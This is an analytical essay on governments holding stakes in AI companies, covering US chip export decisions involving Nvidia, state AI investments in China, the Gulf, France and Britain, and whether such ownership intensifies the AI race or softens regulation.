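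In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) notes that the new rule leaves Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. The tightening is slight evidence against the idea that revenue has captured the regulator. But the Treasury collects no tariff on a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, so the new rule probably cost it little.

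Other motives could explain the approvals just as well. Nvidia lobbied hard, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling China older chips would discourage it from developing its own. Trump personally owns as much as $62 million of Nvidia stock, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. An official's own shares create a more direct conflict of interest than shares the government holds for the public, because the official keeps the profit.

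Lutnick has also been accused of protecting Nvidia's sales from enforcement. Officials told Axios that he repeatedly delayed action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, even after Trump had approved it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*. The Commerce Department disputed part of this account, and on 23 November it restricted exports to Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the allegations.

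Trump went further for Nvidia that month than any shareholder's vote would have let him. Huang had resigned over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back, which they did 11 days after he left. The US government owned no shares in Nvidia, so it is hard to say how much more vigorously it would defend a company in which it held a stake.

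### Governments that already own AI companies

Several other governments own stakes in AI companies, and in some of these governments the same person or department both invests in AI and helps govern it.

| Country | Public investment in AI | Who else has a role in regulation or policy |
|---|---|---|
| China | National and local venture funds, plus 1% stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba | The internet regulator, which helped set up a fund behind some of the 1% stakes |
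| United Arab Emirates | MGX, a state-backed AI investor | MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI policy council |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a developer created by the sovereign wealth fund | Humain's chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister |
| France | A small stake in Mistral, held by the public bank Bpifrance | The European Commission, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models |
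| Britain | A £500 million fund for start-ups | The technology department, which also runs the AI Security Institute |

China has the longest record of state investment in AI firms. The Congressional Research Service cites a study which found that, when Chinese AI firms raised venture capital from both the government and private investors, the government invested first in 71% of cases. Its money may have reassured private investors, or government funds may have been willing to back younger companies. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2024 that these government funds tended to choose firms with weaker early results than private funds did, but that those firms then grew faster than the privately backed ones.

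These stakes do not seem to have made China's internet regulator gentler. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to submit them to a security review, whether or not they have state investors. The 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary gave the state a board seat, which officials can use to control what the company's apps show. The regulator gained influence by becoming an owner, but it mainly wanted political control. A regulator can be strict about criticism of the Communist Party while paying little attention to dangerous capabilities. Comparing how long state-backed and private developers wait for approval would be more informative, but no such comparison seems to exist.

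France is the closest case of a government resisting AI rules while it owned part of a developer. Bpifrance invested in Mistral in June 2023. That November, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing that the EU let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral had lobbied against binding rules, and one of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The EU adopted binding rules despite this opposition.

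Bpifrance's stake was tiny, and Germany took the same position as France although its best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, had mainly private investors. Italy had no comparable company to protect. All three governments wanted a European AI industry, which would explain their proposal even if none of them had owned shares. The episode resembles the defence of German carmakers more than a shareholder's defence of an investment.

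The Gulf states and Britain provide even less evidence about leniency. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have relied mostly on voluntary guidelines for AI, so their companies have few binding rules to escape. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot block their release. The new fund backs start-ups, not the large American developers whose models the institute mostly tests.

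The Abu Dhabi state fund MGX has already bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while the US government is still discussing whether to take stakes in leading American developers. MGX's investments complicate the idea of a national race, because Abu Dhabi profits when American developers do well and would lose money if an Emirati competitor overtook them. Its stakes are too small to control any of the three companies.

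### Which comes first, the race or the shares?

The US and China would probably still be racing to develop AI if neither government owned any AI shares. The US government owned no part of a frontier developer when Trump rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026. He wanted to beat China, and he had promoted the industry since returning to office. In China, DeepSeek rattled American investors in January 2025 without being owned by the government. Its founder's hedge fund had paid for the work.

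Governments often buy into AI because they already fear falling behind. Kalash argues that no serious state wants its economy and defence to depend entirely on private or foreign AI, and cites reports that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam in return for public computing power. If the most anxious governments buy the most shares, ownership will be correlated with racing even if owning shares doesn't make governments race harder.

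Owning shares could still make a race harder to stop. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks was mostly worried about surveillance and censorship, but a similar argument applies to the pace of AI development. A president who wanted to slow AI after an accident would have to accept a loss on the public's shares. To measure this effect, researchers would need to find a government that acquired its stake for an unrelated reason, such as rescuing a bankrupt developer, and see whether its policy changed afterwards.

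Other governments might respond to an American stake by asking for their own. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects some countries to demand similar arrangements before they let American developers sell to their citizens. He also expects business customers in Europe and Asia to question whether those developers are still neutral (Business Standard, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*). Large markets such as India or the EU could make such a demand credibly, but a small country that tried would risk losing access to the best models.

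These demands would add up quickly, since ten governments with 5% each would own half of OpenAI. Shared ownership might make the race somewhat less intense, because a government with shares in a leading foreign AI company loses less when its own companies fall behind. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding relies partly on this effect. But each of those ten governments would also regulate a company it partly owned. If all ten hesitated to restrict OpenAI, fewer strict regulators would be left to catch a danger the others missed, as California's regulators did with Volkswagen.
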